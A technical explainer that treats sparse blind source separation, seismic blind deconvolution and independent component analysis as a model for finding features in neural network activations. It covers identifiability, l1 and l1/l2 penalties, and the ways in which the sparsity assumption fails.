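# Sparse blind source separation as a model for finding features in neural networks, and where the sparsity assumption fails

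## Separating mixed signals, and why network activations look like a mixture

Blind source separation recovers individual signals from recordings that contain only mixtures of them. Engineers use it in signal processing to separate brain and heart recordings, overlapping radio transmissions and geophysical survey data. As Kofidis explains in *Blind Source Separation* (2016), "blind" means that both the original signals and the way they were combined are unknown. The method must therefore rely on some general assumption about the signals or the mixing.

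Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, have adopted the same idea. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and a single number in a list rarely has a clear meaning. One hypothesis is that each list is a mixture, or sum, of many meaningful signals, only a few of which are present at any one time. If so, methods built to separate voices and seismic echoes might also separate these signals.

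### Two voices, two microphones

The standard example comes from Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the voices at one moment, x₁ and x₂ are the microphone readings, and the weights depend on how far each speaker stands from each microphone. The voices are the sources, the hidden signals that contribute to the observed mixture. The four weights form the mixing matrix A, so the two equations can be written as x = As. Each column of A corresponds to one source and gives a direction in the space of possible readings. The recording is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its source.

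If we knew A, we could find s by solving two equations, but without it, too many combinations of A and s fit the recordings to tell which is right. For example, a mixing matrix from Hyvärinen and Oja has columns (2, 2) and (3, 1). If the first speaker talks alone at strength 3, then the second alone at strength 2, then both together at strengths 1 and 2, the microphones record (6, 6), (6, 2) and (8, 4). Each row below reproduces those three recordings exactly.

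| Columns of A | Source strengths at the three moments | Non-zero strengths | Sum of absolute strengths, columns rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (3, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) | 4 | 24.0 |
| (2, 2) and (1, −1) | (3, 0), (2, 2), (3, 2) | 5 | 28.3 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (6, 6), (6, 2), (8, 4) | 6 | 32.0 |

The top row shows the true sources. In the middle row, the first "source" is both voices added together, and in the bottom row the "sources" are just the microphone readings. Longer recordings alone can't rule out these false answers, because for any invertible matrix M, the pair AM⁻¹ and Ms gives the same x as A and s at every moment. Finding the true sources therefore requires some assumption about them.

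Some of this freedom is harmless. The recording stays the same if we double a column and halve the strength of its source, flip the sign of both, or list the second speaker first. *Distributed Blind Source Separation from Compressed Mixtures* (2026) states that even without noise, sources can at best be recovered up to order and scale. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the model itself rather than the algorithms. A set of sources and their mixing matrix is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them up to changes of order, sign and scale. The middle row of the table differs by more than such a change, because no reordering or rescaling turns "both voices together" back into one voice.

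### Sparsity as the missing assumption

One candidate assumption is sparsity, which means that most sources are silent at most moments. The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero entries in a list of strengths. The true answer in the table has a total L0 of four, which is lower than the total for either false answer. But three moments are too few to identify the true answer, because columns along (6, 6) and (8, 4) would also give a total of four. A longer recording would distinguish the two, because every moment when the second speaker talks alone falls on the line through (3, 1), and a pair of columns that misses this line needs two non-zero strengths for each of those moments.

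L0 is hard to optimise because shrinking a strength from 2 to 0.01 leaves the count unchanged, which gives no guidance to a training procedure that works by small adjustments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, gives this as the reason researchers often replace L0 with the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, which falls steadily as an entry shrinks. However, lengthening a column and shrinking its strengths to match lowers the l1 norm without making anything sparser. The usual remedy is to hold every column at length 1, as in the last column of the table.

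Instead of assuming sparsity, independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent. It makes its outputs as independent as possible, which works if at most one source follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

Analysts usually call the columns they estimate from data a dictionary, meaning a set of directions whose weighted sums are meant to reproduce the data. The weights for one data point, mostly zeros, are its sparse code. The dictionary corresponds to the mixing matrix, and the code to the source strengths.

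### From microphones to neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call each coordinate of this vector a "neuron" and its value on a given input an "activation". A layer with d neurons therefore represents each token as a point in d-dimensional space.

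Single neurons are poor units of meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic and look for better units, which they call features.

Researchers have never fully agreed on what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered but chemists had not. They chose the third as their working definition: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.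 They conceded that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues now define a feature as a geometric structure, of any shape, in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. These definitions share the idea of a property that the network itself represents, in a form that nobody knows beforehand. A separation method returns only an estimate of a feature, which many researchers call a latent to distinguish it from the feature itself.

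The link to source separation comes from a further step, which is to suppose that each feature has a fixed direction. The activation vector h is then a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength on the current token. This is x = As in other letters. Bricken and colleagues add a constant offset and a demand for sparsity, and describe the resulting problem as mathematically identical to dictionary learning.

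### More features than dimensions

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer also represents more features than it has dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

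Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31, so if two neighbours are both active at strength 1, a reading along either one gives about 1.31. When features are rarely active, two neighbours are rarely active together, and the network can tolerate the interference or filter it out.

Kofidis lists having at least as many sensors as sources among the typical conditions for source separation, and superposition violates it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to show the problem this causes and how sparsity can fix it. Red, green and blue are placed in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0). If a colour may use at most two of the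 three ingredients, each point corresponds to only one colour, and the dark red is recoverable. However, this restriction excludes salmon and white. If salmon appears anyway, a method that relies on the restriction will report dark red with a perfect fit.

Superposition plainly occurs in small trained networks, but Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what carries over to real ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a commercial language model, credits the toy networks with showing that superposition happens in at least some situations. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated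 by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and there is no superposition.

### Where the match is loose

| In the room | In the network |
|---|---|
| Microphone | Neuron, one coordinate of the activation vector |
| Voice | Feature |
| Loudness of a voice | Strength of a feature |
| Column of the mixing matrix | Direction of a feature |
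| Moment in time | Token |

The first three rows of this table don't show the largest differences between voices and features. A voice exists whether or not anyone separates it, and it can be recorded alone if the other speakers stop talking, but nobody has a recording of a single feature to compare with an estimate. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they read the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign of some independent existence.

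Sound waves add up in air as a matter of physics, but the case for treating network activations as a mixture is weaker. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the activation vector there is a sum. But its terms are the outputs of whole components, which change from token to token. The architecture doesn't require these outputs to break down further into fixed directions with variable strengths.

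The comparison between neurons and microphones is also imperfect. A microphone has a fixed position, but the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, since rotating them all and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate doesn't change what the model computes. Tokens also correspond only roughly to moments in a recording. Echoes in a room make each reading depend on earlier moments as well, which signal processing models as convolution. In a transformer, attention has already carried information from earlier tokens into the current vector, so successive vectors are not independent samples.

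Networks are in some ways easier to work with than audio recordings. Their activations have no microphone noise, and researchers can add or remove a direction in the middle of a computation and see how the output changes.

### The argument in six premises

A sparse method returns an output even when its assumptions fail, and Shi and colleagues note that it can still reconstruct the activations in that case. Six conditions must hold for the output to be the network's own features.

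1. Activations are sums of fixed directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this linear representation hypothesis, on which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak one that covers only some concepts. A method that rebuilds the whole activation vector leans towards the strong version, because it will assign directions to the non-linear parts too.

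2. Few directions are active at once. The evidence that Bricken and colleagues offered was modest: the known examples of features in language models looked highly sparse, and many natural variables in the world may be.

3. The directions vary separately enough. If the two speakers in the room always spoke in unison at equal strength, every recording would lie along (5, 3), the sum of their columns, which is the direction of neither voice. No method could then pull them apart.

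4. Only one such decomposition fits the data, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. Shi and colleagues separate this from the question whether a feature's strength is readable from the activations. A strength can be readable while the set of directions behind the data remains undetermined.

5. Training finds that decomposition. A unique answer is of little use if the procedure stops somewhere else, or if the l1 norm, which stands in for the count of active directions, has its minimum at a different dictionary.

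6. Something other than the fit can check the result. All three answers to the microphone problem fit perfectly, and two are wrong. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single measure of whether their decomposition was working and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. Interventions give a harder test, since a claimed feature should change the model's behaviour in the way its description predicts, including in cases that played no part in writing the description.

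## Recovering seismic spikes when the pulse is unknown

Geologists map layers of rock by sending a short pulse of sound into the ground and recording the echoes at the surface. Part of the pulse bounces back wherever one kind of rock meets another. The amount depends on each rock's impedance, which is its density times the speed of sound in it. When a pulse hits a boundary head-on, the reflected share of its amplitude is (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁), where Z₁ is the impedance above the boundary and Z₂ the impedance below. If the upper layer has a density of 2.3 g/cm³ and a sound speed of 3,000 m/s, and the lower one 2.5 g/cm³ and 3,600 m/s, the share is about 0.13.

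Plotted against echo time, these shares form a series called the reflectivity, with a spike at each boundary and zeros in between. The recording, or trace, doesn't show the spikes directly, because every boundary sends back a whole copy of the pulse and neighbouring copies overlap. The usual model is

x = p ∗ s + n,

where x is the trace, p the pulse, s the series of spikes and n noise. The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of the pulse at every spike, multiplies it by the height of the spike and adds up the copies. Take the pulse (2/3, −1/3) and two adjacent spikes (1, 1), far taller than real ones but easy to add. The first spike contributes (2/3, −1/3, 0) and the second contributes (0, 2/3, −1/3), so the trace is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3).

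Recovering s from x is called deconvolution, or blind deconvolution if p is also unknown. Sun and Donoho (2021) point out in *Convex Sparse Blind Deconvolution* that if x, s and p each have N entries, there are N recorded numbers and 2N unknowns. The problem is still more constrained than general source separation. If we write it as x = As, the mixing matrix A has one column per moment, and every column is the same pulse shifted in time, so a pulse of 41 samples leaves only 41 unknown numbers in A.

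### How sparsity entered geophysics

*Sparse multichannel blind deconvolution of seismic data via spectral projected-gradient* (Iqbal, Liu and colleagues, 2016) lists the two assumptions that early blind methods made instead of sparsity. They assumed that the reflectivity is white, meaning that its values at different moments are uncorrelated, and that the pulse is minimum phase, meaning that its energy arrives as early as its frequency content allows.

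The l1 norm was first used to cope with bad data. In 1973 Claerbout and Muir, in *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data*, proposed judging a model by the absolute size of its errors instead of their squares, so that a few wild readings would hardly affect the result, just as they hardly affect a median. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, credit the same paper with the first proposal to deconvolve seismic traces with l1. An l1 penalty acts as a sparse prior when it is applied to the model instead of the errors. Guitton, in a report of the Stanford Exploration Project, distinguishes these two uses and notes that the penalty on the model concentrates the energy in a few peaks. Taylor, Banks and McCoy penalized the model in *Deconvolution with the l1 norm* (1979) to extract spikes from a trace with a given pulse.

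A year earlier, Wiggins had addressed the unknown pulse with minimum entropy deconvolution. This method searches for an inverse filter, a list of weights that undoes the pulse when convolved with the trace. It picks the filter whose output z has the largest ratio ‖z‖₄/‖z‖₂, the fourth root of the summed fourth powers divided by the square root of the summed squares. A single spike scores 1, while four equal values score 0.71. The ratio is closely related to kurtosis, which methods for separating voices also use. According to Sun and Donoho, all of Wiggins's successful examples were visibly sparse, although nobody discussed this at the time.

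Donoho proved in 1981 that if the reflectivities are independent draws from any one non-Gaussian distribution, the best-scoring filter recovers them from a long enough trace, up to scale and a shift in time. The proof covers a whole family of scores, including the ratio l2/l1. Sparsity is therefore sufficient but not necessary, since it is only one way of being non-Gaussian. The Gaussian case fails because filtering a Gaussian series gives another Gaussian series, so the output's distribution has the same shape whether the filter is good or bad. Using the result also requires finding the best-scoring filter. The scores have many local optima, and Sun and Donoho recall that serious people then considered such searches a waste of time.

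### Why the smallest l1 norm can belong to the wrong answer

Another approach is to estimate the pulse and the spikes together, choosing the pair that reproduces the trace and whose spikes have the smallest l1 norm. We have to fix the size of the pulse, as with the columns of a mixing matrix, for example by giving it an l1 norm of 1. This is natural in photography, where the pulse corresponds to the blur from a shaking camera, because each weight is the fraction of the exposure that the camera spent at one position.

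This choice works badly because the l1 norm of the trace is never larger than that of the true spikes. Each spike contributes a copy of the pulse whose absolute values add up to the spike's height, and overlapping copies can cancel but can't add up to more than their total. The trace is itself a permitted answer, with a single 1 as the pulse, so minimising the l1 norm never favours the true spikes over the blurred trace.

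The table compares the true spikes with this no-blur answer for the pulse (2/3, −1/3). Each pair of numbers gives the value for the true spikes first, and the method picks the answer with the lower value.

| True spikes | Trace | l1 norm, pulse with l1 norm 1 | l1 norm, pulse with l2 norm 1 | Ratio l1/l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 2.00 against 1.33 | 1.49 against 1.33 | 1.41 against 1.63 |
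| (1, 0, 1) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 2.00 against 2.00 | 1.49 against 2.00 | 1.41 against 1.90 |
| (1, 1/2) | (2/3, 0, −1/6) | 1.50 against 0.83 | 1.12 against 0.83 | 1.34 against 1.21 |

When equal spikes are adjacent, minimizing the plain l1 norm selects the trace, while minimizing the ratio l1/l2 selects the spikes. *On the Global Geometry of Sphere-Constrained Sparse Blind Deconvolution* (2019) describes a remedy, which is to fix the pulse's l2 norm at 1. This works when a gap separates the spikes but not when they touch. In the last row, every measure gives the wrong answer because the pulse happens to cancel part of the second echo. The resulting trace has only two non-zero entries, as many as the true spikes, so even an exact count of spikes couldn't tell the two apart.

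Researchers who remove blur from photographs had the same problem. The standard approach, maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, picks the most probable image and blur given the photograph. *Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (Freeman, Durand and colleagues, 2009) explained its earlier failures by showing that it mostly favours the no-blur answer. The journal version, *Understanding blind deconvolution algorithms* (Levin, Weiss and colleagues), states that a simple joint MAP estimate is guaranteed to fail under reasonable assumptions about images. Estimating the blur alone worked better, because a blur usually has far fewer unknowns than an image. *A Clearer Picture of Blind Deconvolution* (2014) extended the negative result to every blur of unit l1 norm, for a family of penalties on the differences between neighbouring pixels. It also states that an algorithm starting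 from the no-blur answer can't reach the true one.

Benichoux, Vincent and Gribonval proved in *A fundamental pitfall in blind deconvolution with sparse and shift-invariant priors* that for a large family of penalties on both the pulse and the spikes, the only global minima are trivial. In the simplest case, the spikes have an l1 penalty and the pulse is penalized by a norm that is unchanged by shifts in time. Scale can move freely between pulse and spikes, so only the product of the two penalties matters. That product is at least the norm of the trace. A single spike of height one, with the whole trace as the "pulse", reaches this bound and so minimizes the product. A limit on the duration of the pulse excludes this solution, and geophysicists usually have a rough idea of the duration.

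### The ratio of l1 to l2

The ratio l1/l2 removes the reward for shrinking the spikes, because scaling them all by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. For a series of k equal spikes it is √k, so fewer spikes give a lower value. The ratio is hard to minimise because it has local minima and isn't smooth where an entry passes through zero, and most entries of a sparse solution are zero.

Repetti, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *Euclid in a Taxicab*, replaced it with a smooth approximation and minimised

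½‖p ∗ s − x‖² + λ log[(L₁(s) + β)/L₂(s)].

The first term measures the misfit to the trace. L₁ replaces each |sₖ| with √(sₖ² + α²) − α, which is smooth at zero, and L₂ is √(Σsₖ² + η²). The constants α, β and η are small, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to fit.

1. Start with a flat series for the spikes and a centred Gaussian bump for the pulse.
2. Hold the pulse fixed and move the spikes downhill on the whole expression. The length of the step for each spike comes from a quadratic curve that lies above the expression and touches it at the current point, so that a step can't overshoot. Then clip any spike outside the allowed range. Repeat this 71 times.
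3. Hold the spikes fixed, take one downhill step for the pulse, and bring it back within limits on its values and total energy.
4. Return to step 2 until the spikes barely change.

Repetti and colleagues proved that the procedure converges, but only to a critical point, where the expression is level. This point is not guaranteed to be the lowest, and even the lowest point may not be the true reflectivity.

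The test compared the new method with an earlier l1/l2 method on a simulated trace of 784 samples. The earlier method freezes the denominator at its last value, so each round becomes an ordinary l1 problem. The pulse was a Ricker wavelet, a standard seismic pulse with a central peak and a trough on either side. It was 41 samples long, with most of its energy between 10 and 40 Hz. At the lowest of three noise levels, averaged over 200 draws of noise, the new method reduced the l1 error of the spikes from 0.00379 to 0.00342 and the running time from 106 seconds to 56. At the highest level, the l1 error fell from 0.00530 to 0.00485, but the l2 error was nearly the same for both methods. Both recovered the pulse closely.

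These are good results for a problem with more unknowns than data, but the test conditions were favorable. The trace followed the convolution model exactly. Repetti and colleagues also used information that a survey crew does not have. They chose the constants that brought the estimate closest to the true spikes, and they took the limits on the pulse from the smallest and largest values of the true pulse.

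Scale is still undetermined, since the ratio is the same for a strong pulse and weak spikes as for the reverse. This matters little with voices, but in seismology the height of a spike carries information about the rock. *Resolving Scaling Ambiguities with the ℓ1/ℓ2 Norm in a Blind Deconvolution Problem* (Esser, Wang and colleagues, 2015) resolves the ambiguity using echoes that are otherwise a nuisance, those that bounce off the surface back into the ground and produce echoes of their own. An echo that has reflected twice is proportional to the product of two reflectivities, so halving the spikes and doubling the pulse no longer reproduces the trace. The paper proves that the l1 norm still biases the answer away from the true scale. The ratio l1/l2 has a local minimum at the true scale, provided that the first generation of repeat echoes never coincides with the original ones.

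The starting point affects the results of all these methods. *Sparse Blind Deconvolution Based on Scale Invariant Smoothed ℓ0-Norm*, by Nose-Filho, Jutten and Romano, recommends different initial filters for different types of pulse. For images, *How Diffusion Prior Landscapes Shape the Posterior in Blind Deconvolution* (2025) concludes that MAP estimation needs a good starting point even when a modern generative model supplies the prior.

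Sun and Donoho quantified how good the initial guess of the pulse must be. They minimise the l1 norm of the filtered trace under one linear constraint computed from that guess. This problem is convex, so it has no false local minima. To measure the quality of the guess, they convolve it with the true inverse filter. A perfect guess gives a single spike, while a poor one gives a second entry almost as large as the first. The method recovers the exact inverse filter, up to scale and shift, in the limit of a long trace if the ratio of the second-largest entry to the largest is at most 1 − q, where q is the fraction of time points with a spike.

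For the pulse in the table, the inverse filter is proportional to (1, 1/2, 1/4, …). Even the guess "no blur" has a ratio of 1/2, so it is good enough if at most half of the moments contain spikes. The unlucky overlaps in the table matter less in a long trace, where many other spikes don't overlap in the same way. However, the guarantee assumes that spikes occur at random, independent positions and that the pulse has an inverse. A Ricker wavelet has no inverse because its values sum to zero, so convolution with it erases any constant part of the reflectivity.

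### When sparse spikes stay ambiguous

No algorithm can help if two sparse answers fit the same trace. Choudhary and Mitra (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Blind Deconvolution Part II*, give an example without noise:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Pulse | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |

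Both produce the same trace of 17 entries, which alternates between 1 and 0 up to the fifteenth entry and ends with two zeros. They match because convolving two lists is the same as multiplying the polynomials that have those lists as coefficients. The trace here is (1 + z²)(1 + z⁴)(1 + z⁸). The factor 1 + z⁴ belongs to the pulse and 1 + z⁸ to the spikes, but 1 + z² can belong to either. Each answer has six non-zero entries across the pulse and spikes. A method that selects the sparser reflectivity will choose the second answer, even if the first is true.

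Such cases also occur when the values aren't neat integers. Choudhary and Mitra proved that for almost any pattern of zeros in the two lists, there is a family of ambiguous pairs with that pattern. The family is only a small part of the set of all pairs, though. If the zeros in each list form one unbroken run, it has two dimensions fewer than the full set. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every sparse signal, but it doesn't show that a typical one is ambiguous. Without sparsity, almost every pair is ambiguous when both lists have an even length. Choudhary and Mitra recommend coding the signals before transmission, which is possible in radio but not for a signal determined by the Earth.

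*Identifiability and Stability in Blind Deconvolution under Minimal Assumptions* (Li, Lee and Bresler, 2015) gives a more encouraging result. Suppose the signal is a sum of s₁ directions from one dictionary and the pulse is a sum of s₂ directions from another. For almost all dictionaries, more than s₁ + s₂ measurements are enough to determine a given signal and pulse up to scale, and more than 2(s₁ + s₂) are enough for all such pairs at once.

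Plain spikes in time are one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows, as the ambiguous example confirms. No list in that example has more than four non-zero entries, and its 17 measurements exceed 2(4 + 4) = 16, yet two answers fit. Counting unknowns against measurements is therefore little help in judging identifiability until we know which directions the dictionary contains.

Nose-Filho and colleagues give a condition that does apply to plain spikes. If the combined response of the pulse and the inverse filter is shorter than the smallest gap between spikes, copies of that response never overlap, and any filter that fails to undo the pulse leaves more non-zero entries than the true signal has. Minimising the number of non-zero entries then recovers the spikes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and thinly layered rock will often violate it.

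### What real rock does to the assumption

Claerbout observes in *Blocky models* that sedimentary sections tend to fluctuate randomly, and that one homogeneous material continues for a distance only sometimes. A uniform stretch gives zero reflection except for a spike at each end. Where the rock fluctuates, almost every moment has some small reflection, and a sparse method has to replace these with a few larger spikes or treat them as noise.

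Nose-Filho and colleagues simulated both situations and scored each method by the correlation between its output and the true series. The first test had three spikes, spaced 60 samples apart. In the second, about 30% of the samples had a spike, the rest had small random values, and the trace contained noise.

| Method | Three isolated spikes | Dense series, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fitted with the true series known | 0.94 | 0.90 |
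| Prediction-error filter, which assumes a white series and a minimum-phase pulse | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Minimum entropy deconvolution | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Smoothed count of spikes, best setting | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Minimum entropy deconvolution lost most of its advantage, and in this run it did worse than the older filter, which doesn't assume sparsity. The smoothed count's performance declined less. Over 100 simulated runs at each setting, all the blind methods did worse as the series became denser.

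In field data, the pulse also loses its high frequencies as it travels, so deep and shallow boundaries return different shapes. In *Modeling data error during deconvolution*, Claerbout and Guitton report that a sparse penalty easily solved a complicated simulated case that least squares couldn't, but that the results on field data were disappointing. They therefore proposed a separate noise term for whatever doesn't fit the convolution model.

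Neighbouring traces help somewhat because sensors close together record the same pulse. Iqbal and colleagues estimate one pulse from many traces and then update all the reflectivities. The layers beneath adjacent sensors are also nearly the same, so most of the difference between two adjacent traces is noise, and half the variance of that difference estimates the noise variance in each trace.

This similarity also limits what we can learn from neighbouring traces. If x₁ = p ∗ s₁ and x₂ = p ∗ s₂, then x₁ ∗ s₂ = x₂ ∗ s₁, which does not contain the unknown pulse. But if the two reflectivities are identical, so are the traces, and any series satisfies the equation as long as we use it for both. A second sensor above the same layers therefore adds almost no information. The similarity also makes agreement between neighbours weak evidence that a result is correct, because a method with a systematic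 error will make that error on both.

Iqbal and colleagues tried their method on 500 traces from a 1976 survey of the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska. They judged the output by its spikiness and by how many weak reflections survived, and they found consistent pulses in three blocks of data. The consistency is some evidence for the method, because it processed each block separately. An l1 penalty produces spiky output whatever the rock is like, so the spikiness isn't evidence that the method worked. They didn't compare the results with data from a well.

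A well log is the closest available thing to a direct measurement of the reflectivity. Engineers lower instruments into a borehole to measure density and sound speed along its length, which gives the impedance of each layer and so the height of each spike. To test an estimated pulse, an analyst can convolve it with these spikes and compare the result with the trace recorded nearby. If the log is available from the start, the analyst can also use it to solve for the pulse, which makes the problem an ordinary deconvolution elsewhere in the survey. But a log used to choose the pulse can't then serve as an independent test of it.

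The check has weaknesses even with a log held back. Logs are measured against depth and traces against time, and analysts often stretch or squeeze the log to fit the trace, which makes a good match easier to get. Logs also show layers much thinner than the pulse can resolve. Two reflectivities that differ only at frequencies missing from the pulse give the same trace, so a match after convolution supports the estimated pulse more than any individual spike. Testing the spikes requires comparing them with the largest impedance contrasts in the log itself, which is possible only where there is a well.

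## Separating voices by independence, and how independence differs from sparsity

Every echo in a seismic trace comes from a single unknown pulse, but when two microphones record two voices, the whole mixing matrix is unknown and the voices may overlap most of the time. Independent component analysis (ICA) compensates by assuming that the sources s₁ and s₂ are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one at some moment doesn't change the probabilities for the other, so p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂). Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition, which only requires that the average of s₁s₂ equal the product of the two averages.

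### From four unknowns to one angle

ICA usually proceeds in three steps.

1. Centre the recordings by subtracting the average of each.
2. Whiten them, which means combining them into new signals that are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Rotate the whitened signals until they are as independent as possible.

The mixing matrix from the two-microphone example, with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), shows what whitening achieves. The recordings are x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. If the voices are uncorrelated with variance 1, the recordings have variances 13 and 5 and covariance 7, and an analyst can measure all three numbers without knowing the matrix. One way to whiten is

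z₁ = x₁/√13 and z₂ = (13x₂ − 7x₁)/(4√13).

Substituting the voices gives z₁ = (2s₁ + 3s₂)/√13 and z₂ = (3s₁ − 2s₂)/√13. Both signals are still mixtures, but the columns of the new mixing matrix, (2, 3)/√13 and (3, −2)/√13, have length 1 and are perpendicular, whereas the original columns were only 27 degrees apart.

This happens for any invertible matrix. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) gives a short proof. The whitened signals and the sources both have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the matrix Ã that connects them must satisfy ÃÃᵀ = I. Apart from harmless sign flips, such a matrix is a rotation. Whitening therefore reduces the unknowns from four weights to one angle for two microphones, and from 100 weights to 45 angles for ten.

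Correlations can't determine the angle, because every rotation of z₁ and z₂ gives another uncorrelated pair with variance 1. The last step needs some other property of the sources.

### Why Gaussian sources can't be separated

Two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with zero mean and equal variance depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. A scatter plot of the two sources is a round cloud. Any rotation of the sources gives another pair of independent Gaussians with the same joint density, so a longer recording doesn't help identify the original pair.

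Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed that this is the only obstacle of its kind. If the recordings are exactly x = As with a fixed, invertible square matrix A, the sources are all independent of one another, and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scale of its columns. The theorem doesn't cover more speakers than microphones, because A is then not square. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, proved a separate theorem for that case.

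According to *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2015), Comon's proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent sources are independent, every source with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. A wrong rotation always spreads at least two sources over several outputs, so the outputs can be independent only if at least two sources are Gaussian. The sources can therefore still be separated when only one is Gaussian.

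The problem doesn't require full independence. Ribot and colleagues replace it with pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. Two people who raise their voices at the same moments satisfy this condition. Their loudness is related, but the sound pressure of one voice at any instant is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the other is doing. Ribot and colleagues proved that the mixing matrix is still identifiable in general, although the sources must then meet a stricter requirement than being non-Gaussian. They also proved that dropping the condition for even one ordered pair of sources generally makes the matrix unidentifiable from the cumulants of any single order, the statistics their method uses.

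### Finding the angle with kurtosis

Comon's theorem guarantees a unique answer but doesn't give a way to compute it. A sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so many algorithms search for the outputs that are furthest from Gaussian.

Excess kurtosis is one measure of that distance. For a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. A signal with a sharp peak and heavy tails has a positive value and is called super-Gaussian, while a flat or two-peaked signal usually has a negative value and is called sub-Gaussian.

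Suppose that a candidate output is y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the candidate direction and the first source. If the sources are independent, the average of y⁴ is

cos⁴θ (k₁ + 3) + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + sin⁴θ (k₂ + 3),

where k₁ and k₂ are the excess kurtoses of the two sources. The terms that contain 3 or 6 add up to 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)² = 3, so the excess kurtosis of y is

cos⁴θ k₁ + sin⁴θ k₂.

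The Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential that roughly resembles speech, has an excess kurtosis of 3. With two Laplace sources, the output's excess kurtosis is 3 at 0 degrees, falls to 1.9 at 30 degrees and 1.5 at 45 degrees, then rises back to 3 at 90 degrees, where the output is the second voice. For the whitened signal z₁ in the example above, it is 1.7. Turning the direction until the excess kurtosis peaks recovers a voice. For sub-Gaussian sources, excess kurtosis is negative and the peaks become troughs, so algorithms maximize its absolute value.

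FastICA finds the peak quickly. It starts with any direction w of length 1 and repeats the update

w ← average of z(wᵀz)³ − 3w,

rescaling w to length 1 each time. To find further sources, it keeps the new directions at right angles to the earlier ones. Hyvärinen and Oja rank it among the most efficient practical rules, and the two-source case shows why. Measured along the true sources, the update turns (cos θ, sin θ) into (k₁ cos³θ, k₂ sin³θ). If the kurtoses are equal, each round cubes the tangent of the angle. A start 30 degrees from the first voice leads to 10.9 degrees after one round, 0.4 after two and 0.00002 after three, assuming that the recording is long enough for the averages to be exact.

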